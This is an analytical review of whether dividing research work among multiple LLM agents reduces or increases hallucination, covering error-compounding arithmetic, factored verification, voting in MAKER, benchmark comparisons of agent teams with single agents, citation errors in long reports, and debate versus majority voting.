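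Four days later, Chase (2025) of LangChain, which makes software for building agents, replied in *How and when to build multi-agent systems* that reading is easier to divide among agents than writing. Agents that read different documents rarely interfere with each other, but agents that write parts of one text or program must make choices that fit together. Anthropic's system is consistent with this because it has a single writer.

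LangChain's developers also switched to a single writer, as they describe in *Open Deep Research*, a post about their research system. Earlier versions had subagents write sections of the report in parallel, which was fast but made the reports disjointed. A single model call now writes the whole text. This experience favours a single writer, but it comes from one team working on its own system.

Yan and Chase disagreed less than the title of Yan's post suggests. Yan approved of how Claude Code used subagents at the time, which was mostly to answer well-defined questions and never in parallel with the main agent's own work. Chase's distinction between reading and writing isn't clean either, because a subagent that reads also writes a summary. Choosing "12% fewer readmissions" as the finding to report is the kind of implicit decision that worried Yan. Conflicts between readers probably do less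 damage, as Chase argues. But they may be harder to spot than clashing parts of a game, which the player can see on the screen, because a fluent writer can merge two conflicting findings into one sentence without anyone noticing.

Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, narrowed the objection. Cognition now uses designs in which one agent makes the changes and the others advise it. In one such design, a second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per submission, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer worked best when it started with none of the coding agent's context. Yan attributes this partly to the shorter text and partly to the reviewer's freedom to question instructions that the coding agent had accepted. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include the number of bugs the reviewer missed. Yan also says that getting a subagent to pass on a discovery that should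 change the other subagents' work is an unsolved problem.

### The arithmetic of parallel branches

In a chain, one agent's error passes through the hands of the next. In parallel branches, each error waits in its own part until the merging agent either catches it or lets it through. Suppose a question has n parts, each finished part contains an error with probability p, and the merging agent catches a share d of the errors. An error then survives in any one part with probability p(1 − d), so if the parts are independent,

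P(error in the result) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

Banu derives this expression for systems in which a central agent reviews all the findings. With p at 10%, it gives these results:

| Parts | No check at merging | 60% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% |
| 5 | 41% | 18% |
| 10 | 65% | 34% |

Banu divides such results by p to get an amplification factor, here the chance of a faulty result divided by one agent's chance of an error in one part. For five parts, it is 4.1 without a check and about 1.8 with one. This ratio compares five parts with one, so it doesn't show whether dividing the work makes a faulty result more likely. A single agent that handled all five parts, with a 10% chance of error in each, would also produce a faulty result 41% of the time. The effect of dividing the work depends on whether it changes p. If shorter contexts halved p to 5%, the chance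 of a faulty result would fall to 23% without a check.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator. Banu warns that such averages over varied tasks can't be used to set values for n or d.

The formula also leaves out mistakes in how the question is divided. If the orchestrator has a separate 10% chance of splitting the question wrongly, and nobody catches it, the 18% in the table becomes about 27%.

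Independence is a strong assumption for agents that search the same web and run on the same model. In the extreme case, all five parts rely on one press release, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. Without a check, the chance of a faulty result drops from 41% to 10%, but all five parts are wrong whenever the result is faulty, so the average number of faulty parts is still 0.5.

Shared errors are also harder to catch. When five findings contain the same error, a merging agent that compares them may take their agreement as confirmation. So d is likely to be lowest when an error has spread furthest.

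A shared base model can have the same effect. If it tends to shorten "12% in two of five hospitals" to "12%", every subagent may do so, and the merging agent may not notice. Yan plays this risk down, arguing that two agents running on one model share only the biases from its training, "which nowadays we can assume is quite high-quality". The argument depends mostly on that assumption, because giving a reviewer a fresh context only protects it from errors that come from the earlier context.

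### Factored cognition and factored verification

The idea that small parts are easier to check is older than research agents. Factored cognition is the proposal that people or models can solve a hard problem by breaking it into pieces, each small enough for a worker who knows little about the rest. Ought, a research non-profit, studied the idea with human workers before turning to language models. Elicit, an assistant for reading scientific papers, began at Ought and later became a separate company.

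George and Stuhlmüller (2023) at Elicit applied this approach to summaries in *Factored Verification*. A model splits the summary into claims and separately estimates the probability that the source supports each one. The method multiplies these probabilities to score the whole summary, with the simplifying assumption that the claims are independent. George and Stuhlmüller tested it on HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with two summaries, one of which contains a subtle hallucination.

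ChatGPT classified 71.2% of the summaries correctly when it checked each claim in a separate call, and 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in one response. This is fairly direct evidence for dividing the work, because the model and the task were the same in both conditions. GPT-4 gained much less. It scored 76.2% with separate checks and 75.5% with an ordinary prompt to reason before answering, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

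George and Stuhlmüller then used the method to count hallucinations in summaries of scientific papers. Each summary answered a real user's question from eight abstracts, and GPT-4 compared its sentences with the abstracts they cited. The researchers read about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts. They agreed every time it labeled a claim supported, but only 66% of the time when it labeled one unsupported, so they multiplied its counts of unsupported claims by two-thirds. They also gave each model the critiques of its unsupported sentences and asked for a revision.

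| Model | Hallucinations per summary | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 | 1.24 |

The models are long out of date, so the comparison between the columns matters more than the levels. Separate critiques helped every model. When GPT-4 instead looked for false claims in its whole summary and then revised it, the number of detected hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13. (That starting figure doesn't match the unadjusted 1.26 reported for GPT-4 elsewhere, so the two tests are hard to compare exactly.)

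The improvement may be smaller than it appears, because the same method guided the revisions and scored them, so a model could improve its score by rewording a sentence that had no error. The two-thirds correction also came from a single round of manual checks, and false alarms may have made up a different share of the flags that remained after revision.

Checking sentences one at a time can't detect an omission, such as leaving out the three hospitals where nothing improved. A checker that splits a text into separate claims also can't check how those claims relate to one another.

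### A million steps without an error

MAKER, built at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, divides a task about as finely as possible. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another. The disks are all different sizes, and the player must move them one at a time without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution alone failed beyond five or six disks.

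Each agent in MAKER makes one move. It receives a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move with the resulting position. Several agents, all running on the small model GPT-4.1 mini, answer the same step independently. MAKER keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3, for example, A wins four to one after the votes A, A, B, A, A.

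To analyse this rule, Meyerson and colleagues assume that a vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes go to a single rival answer. The chance of choosing the right move is then

P(step correct) = p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each vote is right 99.9% of the time, a modest lead makes an enormous difference over the whole puzzle.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are correct |
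|---|---|
| 1 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a lead of k = 3, MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

Voting is affordable here because each part is small. Two votes count as the same answer only if they match exactly. If each agent made 500 moves with 99% accuracy per move, fewer than 1% of its answers would be entirely correct. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost model, solving the whole puzzle this way would cost more than a hundred times as much as solving it with one move per agent.

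Errors were less independent than the formula assumes. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two runs of the model never failed on the same step, but in the full puzzle the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than independence would predict. MAKER removed some of these shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, since both tended to accompany confused reasoning. One step still took 18 rounds of voting. If a model has blind spots on a task as uniform as moving disks, subagents built on one model probably have them too when reading evaluations.

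Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any single wrong one. When a wrong answer is more likely, voting lowers accuracy. In the same two-answer race, voting with k = 3 reduces a model's accuracy from 40% to 23%. If most subagents summarise the evaluation as "12% fewer readmissions", a vote will select that wording over the accurate one.

The puzzle has three features that research tasks mostly lack. Every step has one correct answer, so a program can tell whether two votes agree. The prompt supplied the strategy, so no agent had to plan. And a short description of the disks contains everything the next agent needs, so a handoff loses information only if an agent makes a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing, but they leave open-ended steps to future work. They report promising early results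 from a version that also divides the task itself, but they tested it on multiplying large numbers, where each problem still has one right answer.

Some steps in writing a report resemble moves in the puzzle. Several agents could usefully vote on how readmissions changed at the third hospital, because the question has one answer in one table. Voting is less suited to whether the programme works, because that answer has many acceptable wordings and careful readers may disagree for good reasons. If only one subagent out of five has read about the night nurses and doubts the programme for that reason, the other four will outvote it.

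## Teams of agents compared with single agents

To learn whether dividing the work prevents hallucination or causes it, researchers need to compare a team with a single agent that has the same model, tools and token budget. A better model or search engine could easily matter more than the number of agents, and a larger budget allows more searches. If one search has a 30% chance of finding the table that lists all five hospitals, five subagents searching independently would find it 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5), but so would a single agent that ran five such searches.

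A fair comparison also counts unsupported claims, but most studies report only a task score, such as the share of right answers. A system might score well for correctly advising the hospital manager to pilot the programme first, even if it justified that advice with an invented savings figure.

A comparison at equal token budgets can isolate the effect of dividing the work, but it can't show a user which product writes the better report. A single agent may be unable to use a million extra tokens because its context is full, and a team is then a practical way to use them.

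### Gains that come with more tokens

On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The team probably used far more tokens than the single agent, so the gain could come from the extra reading as much as from the division of labour. Anthropic estimated that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, but that estimate doesn't compare them with a single research agent. Anthropic's post gives no separate results for factual or citation accuracy, so the 90.2% doesn't show whether the team's reports contained fewer unsupported claims.

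*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same budget of thinking tokens and found that single agents did better on multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) summarises the result by saying that a single model recovers much of the reported advantage of debate between agents if it answers several times and keeps the most common answer. Some of the apparent benefit of collaboration may therefore come from extra attempts. Like MAKER's voting, choosing the most common answer doesn't carry over directly to long reports.

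### Success rates across six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, which in its revised version covers 260 combinations of model, task set and architecture, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work without communicating, and a final step combines their outputs. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and reviews the results. In a decentralised team, the agents exchange messages directly. In a hybrid team, the agents have an orchestrator and also message each other. They kept the prompts and tools the same throughout.

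| Task set | Success rate, single agent | Change with independent agents | Change with a centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on web pages) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
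| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

(The changes are relative, so +81% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.)

Averaged over all tasks and team designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Teams helped most with financial analysis, where one agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news. They did worst at PlanCraft, where each action changes the materials available for the next. On BrowseComp-Plus, the task closest to web research, the decentralised team did best, but it raised the success rate only from 31.8% to 34.7%.

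Kim and colleagues' most robust finding is that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If this holds for research, the case for teams on any given kind of question will weaken as models improve. But the threshold is based on only six task sets, and teams don't always help below it. On Terminal-Bench, single agents succeeded well under 45% of the time, and centralised teams still did worse.

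Kim and colleagues matched single agents and teams on reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. They report almost identical success rates for single agents and centralised teams (46.6% and 46.3%), but 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams. These figures imply that the centralised teams used about three times as many tokens in total, perhaps because messages between agents fell outside the matched budget. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, and they still had no average advantage.

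The budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens also suggests that the tasks were fairly small. Anthropic built its team of agents for questions with more material than fits in one context window, so this experiment probably provides little evidence about those questions.

### An amplification factor of 17.2, or of 1.05

The amplification factors mentioned earlier, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams, come from the same work. The original version defines the amplification factor as

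amplification factor = team's error rate ÷ single agent's error rate

and describes it as a relative probability of failure. The published numbers can't be that. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.534, or about 1.9.

In the revised version, Kim and colleagues call the figures trace-level factors. They derived them by analysing the tokens in the record of a whole run, not by counting failed tasks. They also report 4.6% amplification for independent agents, but this refers to the factual error rate. The three measures give very different results.

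| Measure | Independent agents ÷ single agent | Centralised team ÷ single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the record of the run | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Failed tasks (calculated from the success rates) | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Factual error rate | 1.05 | about 0.77 |

(The 0.77 is an average for the three kinds of team whose agents communicate.)

A centralised team makes more than four times as many errors as a single agent by one measure, and about a quarter fewer by another. These results could both be true if the agents make many mistakes during a run and the orchestrator removes most of them before the end. Independent agents have 17 times as many errors in the record as a single agent, but a factual error rate only 5% higher. An orchestrator can't explain that difference, since nobody reviews their work. It seems possible only if most of the extra errors never reach the output or don't concern facts.

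Longer runs don't explain the independent teams' error factor of 17.2. Those teams took 11.4 turns on average, against 7.2 for single agents and 27.7 for centralised teams. Kim and colleagues applied one trace-level value per architecture to every task set, so the factor can't show where errors multiply. It also didn't significantly predict success on its own once their statistical analysis included other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

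The factual error rate is the figure closest to the hospital manager's concern. Teams whose agents review one another's work made fewer factual errors than single agents, and teams without such review made slightly more. Kim and colleagues used checkers built for each kind of task, but didn't test whether a cited source supports a claim in a report.

Kim and colleagues also sorted errors by type. They built on *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which identifies 14 ways such systems fail, and grouped these failures into problems of specification, misalignment between agents, and verification. Any of these problems can lead to false content. An orchestrator might leave "small hospitals" out of an assignment, two subagents might use "readmission" in different senses, or a reviewer might approve a figure of "12%" without opening the table it came from.

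Context omission, one of Kim and colleagues' error categories, resembles the loss of "in two of five hospitals". An agent makes this error when it fails to refer to something established earlier that the current step needs. The rate was 15.8–25.2% at baseline, 24.1% for independent agents and 8.3% for centralised teams. The low rate for centralised teams is surprising if details get lost in handoffs. An orchestrator that receives several short findings may be able to restore what one agent forgot. If each finding summarised a forty-page evaluation, the orchestrator would have only the summaries to work from.

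### Hallucination inside clinical reasoning

Jang and colleagues measured unsupported content directly. They scored the written explanation accompanying each answer because a doctor acts on the stated reasons as well as the conclusion.

The study compared a single model with three kinds of team. In the panel, three specialists answered separately, and a moderator kept only what at least two of them supported. In the debate, three agents read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds before another agent wrote the final answer. In the hierarchy, three agents proposed answers, three more read all the proposals and answered again, and a last agent combined the results. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the last one always received the original case as well as the others' answers.

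The models were GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all with reasoning modes off. Each system worked through 200 items on each of three tasks: medical exam questions, questions about a patient's discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in a discharge summary and explaining what is wrong with them.

A judge model split every explanation into claims. On the exam questions, it counted claims that the reference material (an expert's explanation plus 346,691 passages from medical texts) contradicted or could neither confirm nor refute. On the other two tasks, it counted claims that contradicted the patient's records or each other. It didn't count claims that the records just didn't mention, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in research reports. By that rule, "the programme saved each hospital $400,000 a year" would pass,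 because no document in the hospital example contradicts it.

Four models, three kinds of team and three tasks make 36 comparisons with a single model. In 12 of them, the change in hallucination was distinguishable from zero. Hallucination fell in four, all with teams of GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread across the other three models. If teams had no effect, 36 independent comparisons at this level of confidence would produce about two such results by chance, so most of the 12 are probably real. Small effects in either direction could have gone undetected in the other 24.

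No team design was reliably better than another, and the model mattered much more than the design. On the exam questions, GPT-5.4-mini had a hallucination rate of 15.3% alone and 13.1–14.3% in teams. Llama's was 29.7% alone and 32.5–35.1% in teams.

Teams looked better on task scores than on hallucination. They beat the single model's score in 23 of the 36 comparisons, and a team had the best score on every task. Within any one model, though, a better score didn't reliably go with less hallucination. The type of error can also matter. A checker that looked only for contradictions would have recorded an improvement for DeepSeek's panel, which reduced the share of contradicted exam claims from 5.6% to 4.9% but raised the share that the references could neither confirm nor refute from 14.7% to 17.4%.

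Like voting, the panel's rule keeps a mistake that two specialists share and discards a true finding that only one noticed. Jang and colleagues cite *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2026), which found that unsupported claims spread through a group until its members seemed to agree on them. Their own study doesn't measure omissions, so it can't show how often the panel discarded true findings.

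### More agents, or a better final agent

Jang and colleagues then increased the teams from three agents to seven, using GPT-5.4-mini and Llama on the exam questions and the discharge notes. Only one of the 12 resulting changes was distinguishable from zero. On average the hallucination rate rose by 0.5 percentage points on the exam questions and fell by 0.2 points on the notes.

Replacing the final agent had a much larger effect. Jang and colleagues kept the hierarchy's proposals and changed only the model that combined them. The table gives the share of claims that contradict the reference material or the patient's records.

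| Model proposing answers | Model writing the final answer | Exam questions | Discharge notes | Finding unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 2.1% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Llama | 3.1% | 1.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama | GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4% | 3.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama | Llama | 14.8% | 12.9% | 36.3% |

With these two models, hallucination was high only when the weaker one, Llama, held both positions. The mixed teams did about as well as GPT-5.4-mini alone, which had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on the exam questions, so adding Llama's proposals gained little.

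This seems to favour spending money on the writer. That may not work as well in a research system, because the final agent in this study could read the patient's notes itself. A strong writer that receives only "up to 12% fewer readmissions" cannot see the evaluation behind that figure. Kim and colleagues found that on BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams did better with strong subagents and a weaker orchestrator than the other way round. The two results are compatible if a strong final agent helps mainly when it can see the evidence.

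### Whether a model can use a correction

In every team in the clinical study, a model at some point revises text written by copies of itself. Jang and colleagues suspected that teams help only models that are good at such revision. They showed each model the hallucinations that the judge had found in its explanations, sometimes with the passage each one contradicted, and asked it to answer again.

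| Model | Average change in hallucination rate in a team | Average change after seeing its own errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 points | −2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | +0.2 points | −1.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +1.7 points | +0.3 points |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. With only four models, that would happen by chance once in 24 times, and Jang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that one ability causes the other. DeepSeek also partly breaks the pattern, since it made good use of corrections but gained nothing from working in a team.

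The second column probably overstates the performance of all the models. Jang and colleagues reran only the items in which the judge had found an error, and a second attempt at those would tend to look better even without feedback. The models also used a less random setting for the new answers than for the originals. A rerun without the list of errors would show how much of the improvement came from the corrections.

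Llama's results fit the earlier repair-and-spoil model well, and they show that an agent like this can correct the errors it is shown and still leave the text worse. On the discharge notes, Jang and colleagues pointed out 17 self-contradictions to Llama, and it removed all but 6. But it introduced 19 new ones while rewriting other answers, so the total rose to 25.

The study strengthens its comparison of teams and single agents by using the same model for both and measuring unsupported content separately from the task score. However, it limits tokens per turn rather than in total, so the budgets are unequal. The single model makes one call, while the panel makes four and the hierarchy makes seven. Since the teams mostly failed to reduce hallucination even with more computation, a stricter budget would be unlikely to help them.

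The absolute rates are rough, because two people who labelled a sample of the exam claims agreed on only 64% of them. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

The study provides only indirect evidence about long reports. The agents all received the same case, which fit in 8,192 tokens, and wrote a brief explanation of one answer. They didn't search, use tools or divide the material. Because the final agent had the source, it could still see any qualifier that a subagent's summary left out. The study therefore tests whether several agents reason more faithfully about evidence they share. It doesn't test the handoffs that seem most likely to cause problems in a research report.

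### Citations in full reports

*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) tested long reports. Experts wrote 100 research tasks, such as market analyses and literature reviews, that require current information from the web. Seventeen systems wrote reports, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them. The multi-agent systems averaged six to seven points more out of 100 than single models with web search, but the groups ran on different models, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the number of agents.

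Three of the systems ran on GPT-5, so they make a better comparison. They were GPT-5 itself with web search, LangChain's Open Deep Research, and Deerflow+, a multi-agent system the researchers modified.

| Score out of 100 | GPT-5 alone | Open Deep Research | Deerflow+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 71.6 | 81.0 | 78.8 |
| Consistency within the report | 68.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Coverage of what the user asked for | 83.4 | 65.3 | 61.6 |
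| Claims with a citation attached | 69.0 | 77.2 | 81.4 |
| Average | 73.1 | 73.7 | 72.9 |

The averages are almost equal, but the teams attached citations more consistently and covered much less of what the user had requested. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower coverage to the system retrieving more pages than it can hold, which forces it to compress them. This is consistent with the tendency of summaries to drop qualifiers. But like Anthropic's completeness score, this measure of coverage might not detect the loss of the three hospitals where nothing improved.

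The score for attached citations mainly reflects whether a claim has a source at all. It falls by ten points for roughly every two uncited claims, so Open Deep Research's eight-point lead amounts to one or two fewer uncited claims per report. Wang and colleagues examined whether the sources support the claims, using a judge that opened the links, for three leading systems on two kinds of task. The table shows the average number of errors per report for the two systems that ran on GPT-5.

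| Error | GPT-5, wide search | Open Deep Research, wide search | GPT-5, market analysis | Open Deep Research, market analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link doesn't work | 4.2 | 5.0 | 11.1 | 11.9 |
| Page is irrelevant | 1.7 | 5.2 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Page doesn't support the claim | 13.3 | 19.7 | 43.8 | 68.4 |
| Total | 19.2 | 29.9 | 65.0 | 91.9 |

(The paper's text gives 91.9 as the number of unsupported claims in market analysis, but its table shows that this is the total for all three kinds of error.)

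Open Deep Research, the team, made about 50% more citation errors than the single agent on the same model, GPT-5. This is the most direct evidence here on unsupported claims in long reports, but it compares counts of errors, not rates. If Open Deep Research attached 50% more citations than GPT-5 did, the share of bad ones would be about the same. The count also treats each citation separately, so a claim with five sources that don't support it adds five errors. A system that cites more can therefore look worse than one that gives the same claim a single bad source or none.

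The third system Wang and colleagues checked this way was xAI's Grok-4 Deep Research, which they classify as a single agent. It made 47.0 errors per report in wide search and 74.2 in market analysis. In wide search it made more errors than the team on GPT-5, so two single agents can differ more from each other than a team differs from a single agent.

xAI's multi-agent version, Grok-4 Heavy, had exactly the same score for attached citations as the single-agent version (64.7). This makes it less likely that having several agents is what improved that score for the two GPT-5 teams. Deerflow+ has a simpler explanation, because Wang and colleagues had added a step that checks its citations against its reference list. A single agent could have the same step.

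Wang and colleagues chose settings to get the best performance from each system, and didn't equalise tokens or tools. Their comparison on GPT-5 therefore uses the same model throughout, but differences in budget, prompts or the treatment of citations could account for the extra errors.

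## Debate between agents

The agents in a research system usually work on different parts of a question. In a debate, they all work on the same question and respond to each other's answers, so that one might notice another's mistakes. In peer debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In judged debate, agents argue opposing sides and a separate judge decides.

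The debating teams in the clinical study by Jang and colleagues didn't reliably hallucinate less than a single model. Research on other tasks helps explain why.

### The procedure and its first test on factual text

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, described a form of peer debate that many later studies build on:

1. Several copies of a language model answer the question independently.
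2. A program shows each agent the other agents' answers, including their reasoning.
3. Each agent writes a new answer, using the others as advice.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.
5. If the agents still disagree, the program combines their answers, usually by taking the most common one.

Suppose three agents have read the hospital evaluation. Two write that the programme cut readmissions by 12%, and the third writes that it did so in two of five hospitals. After the exchange, the first two might add the missing qualifier, or the third might drop it because the other two left it out. The procedure itself does not favour the better outcome.

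The wording of the instructions affects how easily agents concede to each other. Du and colleagues found that their agents were rather agreeable, and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

In one test of debate on factual text, ChatGPT wrote bullet-point biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists. ChatGPT then judged whether each biography was consistent with each fact in a list about that person taken from Wikipedia, answering yes, no or uncertain. A single agent scored 66.0%, an agent that reflected on its own draft scored 68.3%, and three agents debating over two rounds scored 73.8%. The margins of error were between two and three points, so debate's gain over a single agent is probably real.

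What the gain means is less clear, because the researchers ignored the uncertain verdicts. The score therefore seems to be

score = facts judged consistent ÷ (facts judged consistent + facts judged inconsistent)

A biography that agrees with six reference facts and contradicts three would score 6 ÷ 9, or 67%. If the agents delete two of the incorrect statements and the judge answers "uncertain" for those facts, the score rises to 6 ÷ 7, or 86%, although the biography has gained no correct information. Du and colleagues observed that agents tended to disagree about facts the model was unsure of, and then to leave them out. Leaving out a doubtful date is sensible, but in the hospital report, the same habit could remove the result from the three other hospitals if only one agent had found it.

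The score also doesn't account for invented facts that have no counterpart in the reference list, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent wrote that a computer scientist had won a nonexistent prize, its score would not fall.

### Voting without any discussion

A debate does two things at once. It collects several answers, and it lets the agents talk. Collecting several answers can improve accuracy without any discussion. If three agents are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, and wrong agents all choose the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong with probability

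3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

This nearly halves the error rate, but only if the agents make their mistakes independently. If they are always wrong on the same questions, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single agent. The middle column below shows a mixed case, in which the agents all give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest.

| Agents | Majority wrong, independent errors | Errors shared on half the questions | Identical errors |
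|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 12.9% | 20.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 11.0% | 20.0% |

In the mixed case, no number of agents can bring the error rate below 10%. Copies of one model that all read the same summary, which already omits "in two of five hospitals", are close to the case in the last column.

A study has to compare debate with a vote to find out whether the discussion adds anything. Du and colleagues couldn't make this comparison for biographies, because there is no obvious way to count votes between two lists of facts. On arithmetic, they found that debate scored 81.8% and a vote 69.0%. On school mathematics problems, debate scored 85.0% and a vote 81.0%, but each test had 100 problems, so this smaller difference could easily be chance. The debates also used at least twice as many model calls as the votes.

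*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting with debate on seven sets of questions about arithmetic, mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and which of two AI responses is better. Five copies of a small model answered each question, then either voted immediately or debated first in one of several arrangements. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
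|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best debate arrangement | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Agents that debated did better than a single agent, but agents that voted without debating did better still. Extra rounds of debate made the results worse. When every Qwen agent read all the other agents' answers, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

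Voting's lead over debate is less general than the averages suggest. For Qwen, it comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the debate arrangement that did best overall scored 76%. Without that task, voting averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting stays about two points ahead. On two tasks with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best debates scored almost the same. It seems safer to conclude that debate added little than that it did harm.

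### Why talking can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They represent an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. Its belief in the right answer is

p = weight on the right answer ÷ total weight

The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the weight. After each round, it looks at the answers of the agents it can see, itself included, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. If the agent's own belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to, then

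expected p after the round = p before the round

Suppose three agents each start with a weight of 4 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one, so each is 80% confident in the right answer. One round of debate has four possible outcomes.

| Agents giving the right answer | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5% |
| 2 | 38.4% | 6 ÷ 8 = 75.0% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5% |
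| 0 | 0.8% | 4 ÷ 8 = 50.0% |

The agents become more confident in the right answer about half of the time and less confident otherwise. Their new beliefs, weighted by probability, average exactly 80%. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Another example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but doesn't change on average.

The result concerns each agent's belief, and a majority vote can still be more accurate than a single agent. Voting helps because the agents' errors are partly independent, but discussion makes the agents more alike. Suppose three agents each have an 80% chance of being right and their errors are fully independent. A majority vote before any debate would be right 89.6% of the time. If a long debate then brought them into complete agreement without changing each agent's accuracy, their vote would be right only 80% of the time.

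The theorem also assumes that an agent counts its peers' answers and gives no weight to their reasons, so an agent that quotes the table of five hospitals has the same influence as one that guessed. Much of the theorem's conclusion depends on this assumption, which rules out the main argument for debate, that a good reason should persuade more than a bad one. Only tests on real models can show whether the assumption holds. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents from round to round and found it roughly flat, so these small models apparently didn't favour the better reasons often enough to matter.

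### Designs that break the symmetry

A designer can try to steer a balanced debate toward correct answers. Choi and colleagues first tried a version in which an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy with Qwen after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. A real system can't do this because it doesn't know the right answer, but the result shows how much accuracy drops when agents abandon correct answers.

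They then used the majority answer as a proxy for the correct one. In one variant, agents that already agree with the majority keep their answers. In another, each agent adopts the majority's answer with 30% probability. Both raised the two-round average from 73.3% to about 76%, slightly less than the 76.9% for voting without debate. So these changes mostly limited how much discussion worsened the vote's result.

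Another theorem is more favourable to debate. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), Hu and colleagues (2025) proved that debate can beat a majority vote if at least one agent starts with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative and some further conditions hold. The two theorems describe different situations, so they don't contradict each other. In the hospital example, Hu and colleagues' condition on the starting response might hold if one agent had read the table and the others only a press release.

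Yoa and colleagues built a system, LASE, that tries to hold debates only in such situations. A leader agent first answers alone. The system accepts the answer if the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens indicate enough confidence. Otherwise another agent criticises the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, a supporting agent and then an expert can contribute. Only the leader takes in the others' messages, so the condition of balanced influence in Choi and colleagues' theorem no longer holds in general.

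The table gives results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 mathematics problems.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote between seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate between three agents, two rounds | 74.8% | 11,800 |
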